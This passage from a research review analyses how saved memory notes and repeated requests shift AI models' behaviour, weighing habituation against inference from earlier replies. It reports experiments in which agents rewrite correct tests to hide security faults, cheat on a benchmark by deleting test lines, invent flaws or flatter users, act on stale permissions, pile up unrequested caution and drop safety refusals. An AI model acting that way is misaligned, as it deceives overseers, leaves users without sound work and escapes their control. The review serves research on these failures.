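The opposite shift came from users who wanted stricter feedback. In ten messages, a user described a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and complained about getting reassurance instead of correction. Liang and colleagues call the notes that each model saved from these messages "rigor notes." In a new session, the user shared an argument, a proof or a poem.

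Without memory, the Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With rigor notes, Opus 4.7's rate rose from about 1% to 60.5%, and the rates for Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 reached 64.5%, 53.9% and 45.8%. Fable 5's resistance to permission notes therefore didn't extend to criticism. In one case, Opus 4.7 without memory praised a business argument for rejecting a false choice between old and new customers. With a note from a student who wanted strict marking, it called the same move a straw man.

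Rigor notes had a much smaller effect where the standard was clearer, lowering the grades of strong olympiad proofs by at most about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The proof test also compares each grade directly with a human reference grade, while the argument test relied on another model to decide whether a comment asserted a flaw. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a note would spoil feedback in general.

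This case also fits the definition of the memory trap less well. A user who asks for blunt criticism of her arguments probably wants it for the next argument too, so the note may be within its scope. The model's mistake is inventing flaws to satisfy the note. The main tests of rigor notes use only good work, so they don't show whether the notes also helped the models catch more real errors. That result would distinguish models that had become quicker to criticise everything from models that had become worse at telling good work from bad.

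Notes from users who wanted comfort had the opposite effect. After these empathy notes, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22.0%, and chose the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. About 48% of the empathy notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 92% of the rigor notes, which may help to explain why the rigor notes often had larger effects.

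In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between notes and transcripts when they tested commercial memory software. They simulated users who expressed a misconception in one conversation and asked a related question in a later one. Sonnet 4.6 switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one 1.6% of the time with the earlier chat in context, and 40.2% with short notes extracted by Mem0. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% on moral questions but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on science.

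The software tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. On moral questions, presenting the same full chat as memory also raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%. But this effect of presentation can't explain the gap between notes and transcripts in the permission experiment, because both appeared under the same heading.

### Ten repairs of the same kind

*The Memory Trap* comes closest to testing repeated exposure in an experiment with software tests. A user reports that a test is failing and asks the agent to handle the failure however it thinks is right. In the harmless sessions, the code is correct and read-only, and the test is out of date, so the agent should update the test. The agent keeps one note and revises it over 1, 5, 10 or 15 such sessions.

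Then the same request arrives with the situation reversed. The test is correct, and the read-only code contains a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gives an unknown role administrator rights. The agent should leave the test alone and report the problem. Liang and colleagues measured how often it changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, in 50 cases of this kind:

| Model | No memory | Transcripts of 10 sessions | Note after 1 | Note after 5 | Note after 10 | Note after 15 |
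|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 52.0% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 54.2% | 80.7% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 69.8% | 76.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

More sessions generally made the notes more harmful, but not steadily. Both Sonnet models hid more than half of the faults after a single session. Opus 4.7 changed little until the fifth session, and Opus 4.8 became less likely to hide a fault between the tenth and the fifteenth. That drop may not mean much, because each figure for notes comes from only six notes, each tested 100 times. If a note leads the model to hide faults either nearly every time or hardly ever, the wording of one or two notes could account for the drop.

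Seeing the same request ten times was not enough to make Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 hide more faults. With transcripts of ten sessions, the two Opus models hid no more faults than with no memory, and Sonnet 5 hid faults in only 0.8% of runs. With a note from one session, Sonnet 5 hid faults in 54.2% of runs. Hidden faults increased when the model condensed its experience into a rule, such as Sonnet 5's "Fix pattern (apply every time you see this)". For Sonnet 4.6, however, transcripts alone raised the rate from 11.0% to 44.7%.

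Repetition and success also occurred together here, because updating the test was the right answer every time. Ten sessions with the same request but different correct repairs would help separate their effects.

The agents often detected that something was wrong. In the unknown-role case, Opus 4.7 described a real security bug but still rewrote the test to expect it, citing "our usual pattern". Across the five Claude models, 79% of the altered tests kept the same check and changed the expected answer to the faulty one. Such a test would fail if someone later repaired the safeguard. With notes, GPT-5.6 hid 96% of the faults, compared with 36% without them.

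Fable 5's low rates call for some caution because blocked sessions count as ones in which it hid nothing. Provider blocks ended 47% of its sessions without memory, 39% of those with notes and 90.7% of those with transcripts. After ten repairs, it hid the fault in 8.7% of the sessions with notes that were not blocked.

Liang and colleagues also tested the notes on 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification. The instructions forbid changing the tests, so an honest agent can't pass. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. These rates count any run that reaches 300 messages as honest. Among runs that finished earlier, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, so the notes seem to affect it more than the first rates suggest. In one run, Sonnet 5, given a note, dismissed the ban on changing tests as boilerplate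 and deleted a line from the test.

### Scripted sessions and notes that always load

These rates don't estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use, because Liang and colleagues wrote the sessions to produce a particular preference and chose later tasks to which it should not apply. *MemTrapBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, also plants a rule or belief and then changes the conditions, and its developers call it a stress test.

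Real users are less consistent. Someone who waives confirmation for a file deletion may later complain that the agent emailed a client without asking. An assistant with a record of both has some evidence of which actions the user wants to approve first, while the agents in the permission experiment usually had only the waiver.

The software also loaded the note before every task. An agent that searches thousands of records might not retrieve a note about deleting benchmark results when it handles a payment. Deployed agents also hold many other memories, which might weaken the effect of a single note. Liang and colleagues added harmless profiles about interests such as gardening, and the rate of unsafe actions changed by at most five points in each of eight comparisons.

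A longer profile reduced Sonnet 4.6's average from 80.1% to 52.8%, mainly because the model wrote fewer notes that stated a standing rule. Those that did were about as harmful as before. Three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement, so companies can't rely on unrelated material to weaken the effect of a bad note. Five of the six models came from one company, so it is also unclear how far the results extend to other companies' models.

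### Keeping the limits in the note

Liang and colleagues test only one thing resembling a remedy, the harmless profile. They also suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. For the deletion, a better note might say that on 3 November the user allowed the agent to delete benchmark results in her own project folder without asking her to confirm, and that she gave no permission for other actions. This note is longer than "Just proceed", but a later agent can see from it why the permission doesn't cover payments.

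Other studies have tested parts of this idea. Bensal and colleagues measured sycophancy and also tried three changes to Mem0. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether notes preserve the source of a claim, such as whether it came from the user or a tool. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had models keep notes on permissions that changed over several sessions of procurement, cybersecurity and finance work.

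| Change | Failure measured | Before | After | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that memories may be opinions (Bensal and colleagues) | Adopting the user's error on moral questions | 41.0% | 26.5% | Recall fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Include the assistant's replies (Bensal and colleagues) | Same | 41.0% | 20.3% | Notes often attributed the correction to the user |
| Write a prose summary (Bensal and colleagues) | Same | 41.0% | 12.8% | Recall rose to 75.7% |
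| Label each memory's authority (Zhan and colleagues) | Unauthorised actions | 16.9% | 0.0% | Success on legitimate tasks stayed near 40% |
| Record only permissions from an approver (Cerruti and colleagues) | Unauthorised actions | 27.7% | 13.5% | The rate nearly doubled in cybersecurity |
| Rebuild notes from the full history every three sessions (Cerruti and colleagues) | Unauthorised actions | 27.7% | 4.3% | Up to three times as much text to read |

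Source labels would not be enough for the memory trap. The user did say "no need to check with me", so a label would correctly attribute the permission to her without showing how far it extends. Scope seems to get less attention than other parts of agent memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, found the theme of authority in only 72 of 435 works, fewer than any other theme. Authority here includes whether a permission is current and limited in scope.

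Rebuilding a note from the history works because the history still contains what the old note lost, but the benefit can be brief. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Keeping the original sessions would also let an agent look up the exchange behind a note before it takes a serious action.

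Models may still need a safeguard before they act, even when their notes are correct. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced faulty notes with exact ones, unauthorised actions fell from 99.0% of trials to 1 in 390. But they had chosen two models that never acted without authority when their notes were correct. *The Memory Trap* includes transcripts in which other models misapply an accurate record. This supports another suggestion from Liang and colleagues, that the software should ask the user before a model takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference.

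Asking users every time would bring back the problem they were trying to avoid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time. If the model asked only when it would otherwise skip a check because of an old note, the questions would be rarer and easier to take seriously.

### Showing notes and letting them expire

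That question is also a good place to show the note. A user who sees "Just proceed" in a list of saved preferences may not think of payments, but she is more likely to notice the problem if the agent cites the note before sending $1.2 million. Some evidence suggests that corrections from users work. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study accepted a correction during the original conversation, errors with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Nobody in that study corrected a saved note later, so we can reasonably hope for the same benefit there but not assume it.

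None of these studies tests expiry dates for notes. The natural default is for a permission given during one chore to end with that chore, unless the user says it should last. A mistake then usually leads to just one extra question. A request for kindness after a failed exam could expire within days, while a preference for direct feedback might last until the user changes it.

Restrictions need different treatment, because losing one can remove a safeguard. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the software compacted its context. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Such an instruction should stay in force until the owner withdraws it, and should preferably be stored where compaction can't affect it.

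Notes can also accumulate caution that nobody asked for. When Cerruti and colleagues added the agent's decisions to its history, one round had no effect on its later actions. After three rounds, the share of legitimate requests it carried out was 14.3 points lower than for a control that had received neutral updates. Chu found restrictions that the record didn't support in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. Chu traced most of those in the development tests to the agent's earlier reasoning that an action needed approval. The system prompt had said only "Some actions need approval." A version that explained where such requirements come from cut the unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks, while the agents asked for the approvals they did need about as often as before.

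## Habituation and other explanations of the shifts

When a model refuses a request less often each time it recurs, the change looks much like habituation, as when an animal stops flinching at a repeated noise. Biologists largely agree on the features of habituation, so researchers can check whether the model shows each one. A rival explanation is that the model's earlier replies matter more than the repetition, because the model treats them as evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves.

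### What counts as habituation

Habituation occurs even in organisms without a brain. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) describes it in *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when touched but eventually reopens them if the touching continues, and in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts less and less when repeatedly disturbed. A language model's lack of a nervous system is therefore not in itself a reason to deny that it can habituate.

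The standard description of habituation dates from 1966, when Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics. In Florida State University's version for students, *Characteristics of Habituation*, the response usually falls as a negative exponential function of the number of presentations, and it tends to recover if the stimulus stops. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) revised the list after a meeting of researchers who study many different species. It made few changes of substance but added a tenth characteristic, that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. The revised wording also allows for a linear decline and for a response that rises before it falls, as quoted point by point in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019).

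Researchers disagree about which of these features are essential. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, require only that the response decline with repetition and recover when the stimulus stops. *The mechanism of dishabituation* also requires a strong response to a changed stimulus, followed by dishabituation, a renewed response to the original stimulus. These additional requirements help rule out fatigue, since a tired muscle would respond weakly to any stimulus.

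Smart and colleagues show that two parts are enough to produce both a decline and a recovery: a memory of recent stimuli that leaks away, and a response that weakens as the memory fills. Their simplest version is

dx/dt = βu − αx and y = u / (1 + x^N)

where u is the stimulus, x the memory and y the response. The constants β and α set how fast the memory fills and leaks, and N sets how sharply the response depends on it. Suppose each stimulus adds 1 to the memory and half of the total leaks away before the next one. With N = 1, the first four responses are 100%, 67%, 57% and 53% of full strength, and later ones settle at 50%. If the next three stimuli don't come, the response to the one after that is back up to 89%.

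Repetition can also strengthen a response. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that two independent processes, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it, combine to produce the behaviour. They supported this with experiments on a leg reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and on the startle response in rats. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* explains that the weakening occurs in the direct path from stimulus to response, and the strengthening in a separate system that presumably sets the animal's general level of arousal. In some species, a gentle touch produces habituation and a forceful one sensitization.

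This dual-process theory could describe a model that becomes less cautious when a user politely persists and more cautious after a user threatens suicide. But a theory with two freely adjustable processes can fit almost any curve unless researchers measure each process separately. Groves and Thompson had neurophysiological evidence that different neurons were responsible for the two processes, while the studies of refusals in long conversations have no comparable evidence.

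### A decay curve through three points

The usual formula for an exponential decline is

R(n) = R∞ + (R₁ − R∞) e^(−(n−1)/τ)

Here R(n) is the response to the nth presentation, R₁ is the first response, and R∞ is the level at which the response settles. The constant τ is the number of presentations over which the gap between R(n) and R∞ shrinks to 37% of its size.

In Salmani and Lewis's conversations about medical advice, 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's first replies were safe, 46% of its sixth replies and 28% of its 51st. Taking the last figure as R∞ gives

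0.46 = 0.28 + 0.62 e^(−5/τ), so τ = 5 / ln(0.62 / 0.18) ≈ 4.0 replies

The curve passes exactly through all three points because it has three adjustable values (R₁, R∞ and τ). Almost any process that changed the replies quickly at first and slowly later would produce data that the curve fits equally well.

The other five combinations of model and request give values of τ between 3.6 and 4.5. The similarity of these values only restates the fact that between two thirds and three quarters of each fall had happened by the sixth reply, so it isn't evidence of a fundamental constant.

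A real test of the fitted curve would use the points in between. It predicts a safe rate of 31% at the 13th reply and almost no change after the 21st. Salmani and Lewis found that the rate kept falling well into the conversations, which counts against a single exponential.

Biologists work with much more data. Smart and colleagues describe a study that fitted a three-parameter model to 1,050 responses from each of more than a hundred fruit flies, with each response recording only whether the fly jumped when the light went off. They caution that even then, a good fit does not establish that the model's quantities correspond to any particular mechanism in the fly.

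### Checking the criteria against the evidence

There is little evidence for even the basic requirement of habituation, that a response declines when the same stimulus repeats. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user kept adapting its messages, so the stimulus changed. When Meta's researchers repeated an identical challenge to AI judges, it soon stopped having further effect. Transcripts of ten similar repairs did not make Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 more likely to hide a software fault. The same transcripts did affect Sonnet 4.6, so some models may respond to repetition alone. But the same fix had also succeeded in every session, which could explain the effect instead.

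Elapsed time has no direct effect on a language model, so there is little reason to expect recovery after a pause. Unless the software has added the date, trimmed the conversation or switched models, a user who asks again in the same conversation after a week sends the model the same text as they would have after a minute, and each possible reply has the same probability.

Opening a new chat with no memory restores the original level of caution by removing the history, which is different from recovery that happens when the stimulus stops. Smart and colleagues describe a similar distinction in electronic materials. Nickel oxide responds less and less to pulses of hydrogen, and in one experiment its response returned only after a pulse of ozone.

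A stretch of unrelated conversation is probably the nearest equivalent of a pause for a model. A researcher could make a request many times, talk about gardening for 20 messages, and then make the request again. Yang and colleagues, Salmani and Lewis, and Liang and colleagues all left out the unrelated conversation, so their experiments can't show recovery even in this looser sense.

The evidence on stimulus specificity is mixed. An earlier acceptance was followed by much more compliance than an earlier refusal, even when the accepted request was unrelated, which suggests little specificity. But memories about money worries increased harmful replies mainly to requests about money. Neither result is a proper test, which would give a new kind of request to a model that had already become less cautious about another kind. For example, if fifty requests about lock-picking had lowered a model's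 caution about locks, the test would check whether it was still careful about medicines.

None of these experiments tested dishabituation either. Takehi and colleagues made models more cautious by repeating the original request just before the answer, but dishabituation requires a different stimulus. In a chat, the obvious choice is a shocking request on another subject, which the model would probably refuse. If the model then became more careful about the original request, the cause could be the shock or the new refusal in its context, a confound that doesn't arise with animals. A researcher could separate the two causes by deleting the refusal before asking again.

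If the shifts are habituation, less intense stimuli should lead to a faster or deeper decline, and the request for medical advice was milder than the one about weapons. By the 51st reply, the three models' safe rates had dropped to between 18% and 31% of their starting levels for the medical request and to between 36% and 44% for weapons. The decline was deeper for the milder request in every model, though not consistently faster. This fits habituation, but the threshold formula predicts the same thing without it. If θ rises by the same amount for both requests, the model will still refuse the more harmful one more often. Two requests are also too few to establish a pattern.

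Long-term habituation has a rough parallel in persistent memory. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulate a theory in which an animal comes to associate a stimulus with the place where it occurs. In this theory, the response weakens within a session because the last presentation is still in short-term memory. It starts weaker in a later session because the place reminds the animal of the stimulus. An assistant that loads old records into each new session could also stay lax for weeks, but for the simpler reason that the software puts the earlier text back into its context. Deleting the record should end the effect immediately.

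### A repeated word inside one model

Informal experiments posted on a web forum tested for habituation in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The experimenter gave the model the sentence "The dog barks every night" 20 times in a row and measured the strength of its internal signal for the word "dog" at six layers, which are successive stages of processing.

Between the first and last repetition, the signal fell by 43% at layers 2 and 10, 16% at layer 20 and 35% at layer 30, but rose by 45% at the final layer. With unrelated sentences between the repetitions, the decline disappeared at layer 10 but was still about 34% at layers 2 and 30. When paraphrases alternated with the original sentence, the signal at layer 30 no longer fell.

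The decline may partly reflect position, because the first "dog" is the second word of the text and models often process opening words unusually. Starting with a few paragraphs about something else would have controlled for this. The layer 10 results are harder to explain by position alone, since the decline there depended on how closely the repetitions followed each other, but the experiment used only one word and one model.

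The rise at the final layer also shows why a weaker signal inside a model needn't mean a weaker response. The final layer is closest to the model's output, so the signal that the early layers had damped was strong again by the time the model produced its next word. The experiment included no harmful requests and measured no refusals, so it gives no reason to think that the same process makes a model less cautious.

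### Earlier replies as evidence

The rival account starts from what language models learn in training, which is to continue a text in keeping with what came before. If the assistant in the text has already helped with three similar requests, a fourth helpful reply is a likely continuation. To make this precise, imagine that the assistant could be one of two kinds, compliant or cautious, and that each earlier reply is a clue:

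log-odds of a compliant assistant = prior + n × evidence per example

The prior is the log-odds before any examples, and n is the number of examples. The evidence in one example is

ln [P(reply | compliant assistant) / P(reply | cautious assistant)]

Suppose a compliant assistant accepts 90% of a certain kind of request, a cautious one accepts 30%, and the initial probability that the assistant is compliant is 10%. Each acceptance then adds ln(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.10 to the log-odds that it is compliant, and each refusal subtracts ln(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.95.

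| Earlier replies | Log-odds | Chance that the assistant is compliant | Chance that the next reply helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.20 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 acceptances | 0.00 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 acceptances | 2.20 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 acceptances and 1 refusal | 0.25 | 56% | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce two features of real results. The chance of help levels off because even the compliant assistant refuses one request in ten. A fast change followed by a slow one is therefore not a sign of habituation. A refusal also has more effect than an acceptance, as it did in the cybersecurity test, but this depends on the chosen rates. If the compliant assistant helped 70% of the time and the cautious one 10%, an acceptance would have more effect.

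The account's main advantage is that it explains the direction of the shift. In the cybersecurity test, the models complied much more often after a history of acceptances than after a history of refusals. Habituation to the question can't explain that difference, because the question recurred equally often in both histories.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because *Habituation as optimal filtering* treats habituation itself as a kind of inference. A *Mimosa* loses sunlight while its leaflets are closed, so it should close them only when a touch signals danger. A long run of harmless touches is evidence that the next one will be harmless too. In the threshold formula, the plant's evidence is about the stimulus and lowers h, while the language model's is about the assistant and raises θ.

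A model may not be able to lower h in the way the plant does. The plant survives each touch, which is some evidence that the touches are harmless, but a model in an ordinary chat can't see what the user did with its previous answer. Ten requests for weapons information without any visible disaster are no evidence that the eleventh is safe, although a model might still respond as if they were.

### One hundred planted exchanges

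In 2024, Anthropic reported that models of the time could become less cautious when a long context contained many examples of a compliant assistant. This fits the inference account, but later results support it less clearly. Two accepted requests raised compliance only slightly in the cybersecurity test, and a larger number of bad examples had almost no effect on a newer small model.

That larger dose comes from Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He put 100 exchanges about medicine into the context of Qwen3.5-9B, written as though the model had given the answers itself. In different versions, none, 75%, 90% or all of the answers were subtly harmful. The model then answered new medical questions and three other sets of probes, which tested whether it would turn down extra resources or autonomy, accept being stopped or modified, and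 refuse plainly harmful requests.

| Harmful answers among the 100 | Change in declining extra resources or autonomy (points) | Harmful answers to new medical questions | Medical questions left unanswered | Other probes left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 of 790 |
| 75% | +0.6 | 0 of 219 | 21 of 240 | 26 of 790 |
| 90% | +0.6 | 0 of 204 | 36 of 240 | 31 of 790 |
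| 100% | +0.9 | 0 of 194 | 46 of 240 | 55 of 790 |

A positive change means slightly better behaviour, so the bad examples did no measurable damage on that test. Kaplan could rule out a shift of more than about 2.5 points in either direction. He also found no change in replies to harmful requests, but with only 35 such requests he could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more.

This result is hard to explain with the simple formula. If each bad answer had added 0.1 to the log-odds that the assistant was careless, 100 of them would have added 10, raising a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 96%. The new medical questions were of the same kind as the planted ones, so the bad answers should have been relevant evidence. Yet the model gave no harmful answers to the medical questions it did answer. Each bad answer must have added almost nothing to the log-odds, or something else must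 have overridden their combined effect.

One possible explanation is that the model suspected it was being tested. It mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75% of probes after the harmful examples and 39% after the correct ones, compared with 11% to 15% without examples. It may have recognised that the history was artificial and declined to continue it, as some Claude models did when Wang and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies.

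Another possible explanation is that the model reasoned before answering. Elsewhere in the study, Kaplan changed the model's weights by training it on harmful medical advice. When 75% of the data was harmful, the model became only 1.2 points less likely to turn down extra resources or autonomy with reasoning on, but 30.4 points less likely with reasoning off. Kaplan ran the planted exchanges only with reasoning on, so they might have had a much larger effect on the same model with reasoning off. Some products switch reasoning off to save time and money.

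The harmful examples did often cause the model to keep reasoning until it reached its output limit, leaving the user with neither help nor a refusal. This happened with 19% of the medical questions when all the examples were harmful. The missing answers also leave some doubt about the zeros in the table, because the examples may have had the strongest effect on the questions that the model failed to answer.

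Every version had 100 medical exchanges, so the comparison shows the effect of bad answers but doesn't test habituation, which would be an effect of repetition. A test of repetition would compare the version with 100 correct answers to an empty context.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Repeated exposure could reduce refusals by making a model worse at recognising harmful requests. A model that follows precedent could also refuse less, even if it recognises harm as well as before. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on the model's reply.

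*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* includes such a measure, although its experiments involve no repetition. The researchers gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks both as ordinary conversation and with tools for carrying them out and an instruction to act. Every model refused less often with tools. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, Qwen3-32B's from 96.8% to 29.5%, and Gemma-4-12B's only from 93.5% to 78.0%. Part of the drop appeared when the tools were merely visible, even if the researchers told the model to reply in plain English.

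They then looked at the models' internal activity just before the first word of the reply. A measure of harm derived from conversations still separated harmful from harmless tasks when tools were present, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation. The difference was largest for tasks with the lowest measured harm.

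In the threshold formula, this is a rise in θ with little change in h. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used an AI judge to detect compliance in conversations but searched for the relevant tool calls in the other setting. They also switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering. The comparison still shows that a feature of the context can make a model more permissive without hiding the harm from it.

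A model's persona, the character it takes on as an assistant, may be another such feature. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B depends on persona, and that a compliant persona can suppress a refusal even after the model has done the processing that normally leads to one. Both models are small and old, so larger ones may differ.

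This suggests how precedent could work. A run of helpful replies might move the model towards a more compliant persona, which would make refusals rarer but leave its recognition of harm intact. Zhong and Li did not test whether earlier replies have this effect, so the link remains a guess. Measuring persona and recognition of harm after each reply in a long conversation would test it directly.

### Where the explanations disagree

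Habituation and inference from precedent both predict that refusals can fall quickly and then level off, so measuring more curves of that kind won't settle much. They disagree about what should happen when a researcher changes one part of the history:

| Change or measurement | Habituation to the request | Inference from earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request, but replace every earlier reply with a neutral one | Refusals still fall | Refusals stay about the same |
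| Replace earlier acceptances with refusals | Little difference | Refusals rise |
| Add unrelated conversation before the last request | Refusals recover | Little change, since the earlier replies are still there |
| Interrupt with a startling request and delete the reply to it | Refusals return | Little change |
| Shuffle the earlier exchanges | Recent ones matter most | Order makes no difference |
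| Follow conversations one at a time | Most decline in a similar way | They split into mostly safe and mostly unsafe ones |
| Measure recognition of harm inside the model | It weakens | It stays the same |

Yang and colleagues in effect replaced acceptances with refusals, and the result clearly favours inference. Shuffling an office assistant's memory left most of the rise in unsafe replies in place, which also favours inference. This evidence is weaker, because most of the unsafe replies were leaks and unauthorised promises that had little to do with refusing.

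When a model generates its own replies, the early ones influence the later ones, so small accidents at the start should push otherwise identical conversations apart. In the worked example, two early refusals would cut the chance that the assistant is compliant from 10% to 0.2%, while two early acceptances would raise it to 50%. Salmani and Lewis's transcripts could show whether conversations split this way, though their averages can't. If a model that was safe at the 40th reply was nearly always safe at the 50th too, the conversations had probably split.

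Such a split would not be conclusive. Smart and colleagues report that *Stentor* cells also vary widely in how they respond to repeated taps. Researchers first described each cell as switching between a responsive state and an unresponsive one. Some simulated users may also be more persuasive than others. Starting many conversations from the same early refusal, and many from the same early acceptance, would show whether the first reply itself causes the split.

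Kaplan's result is the most serious difficulty for the inference account. The result could still fit if the model gave the planted answers no weight because it didn't treat them as its own. But the account is hardly testable if any example's weight can be set to zero after the fact. To fix this, researchers would have to specify in advance which examples count, for instance that replies the model wrote count for more than replies a researcher inserted. Replaying a model's own bad answers alongside invented ones of the same length would test that.

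Adding a stretch of unrelated conversation is probably the most informative single change, because habituation, inference and dilution by surrounding text predict different results. Refusals should recover after the unrelated stretch if the cause is habituation, hardly change if it is inference, and fall further if it is dilution. The experiment needs only a fixed probe, a history of repeated requests, and unrelated filler of several lengths. It should also include a control with the same filler but no repeated requests, since unrelated text alone made some models refuse more and others less.
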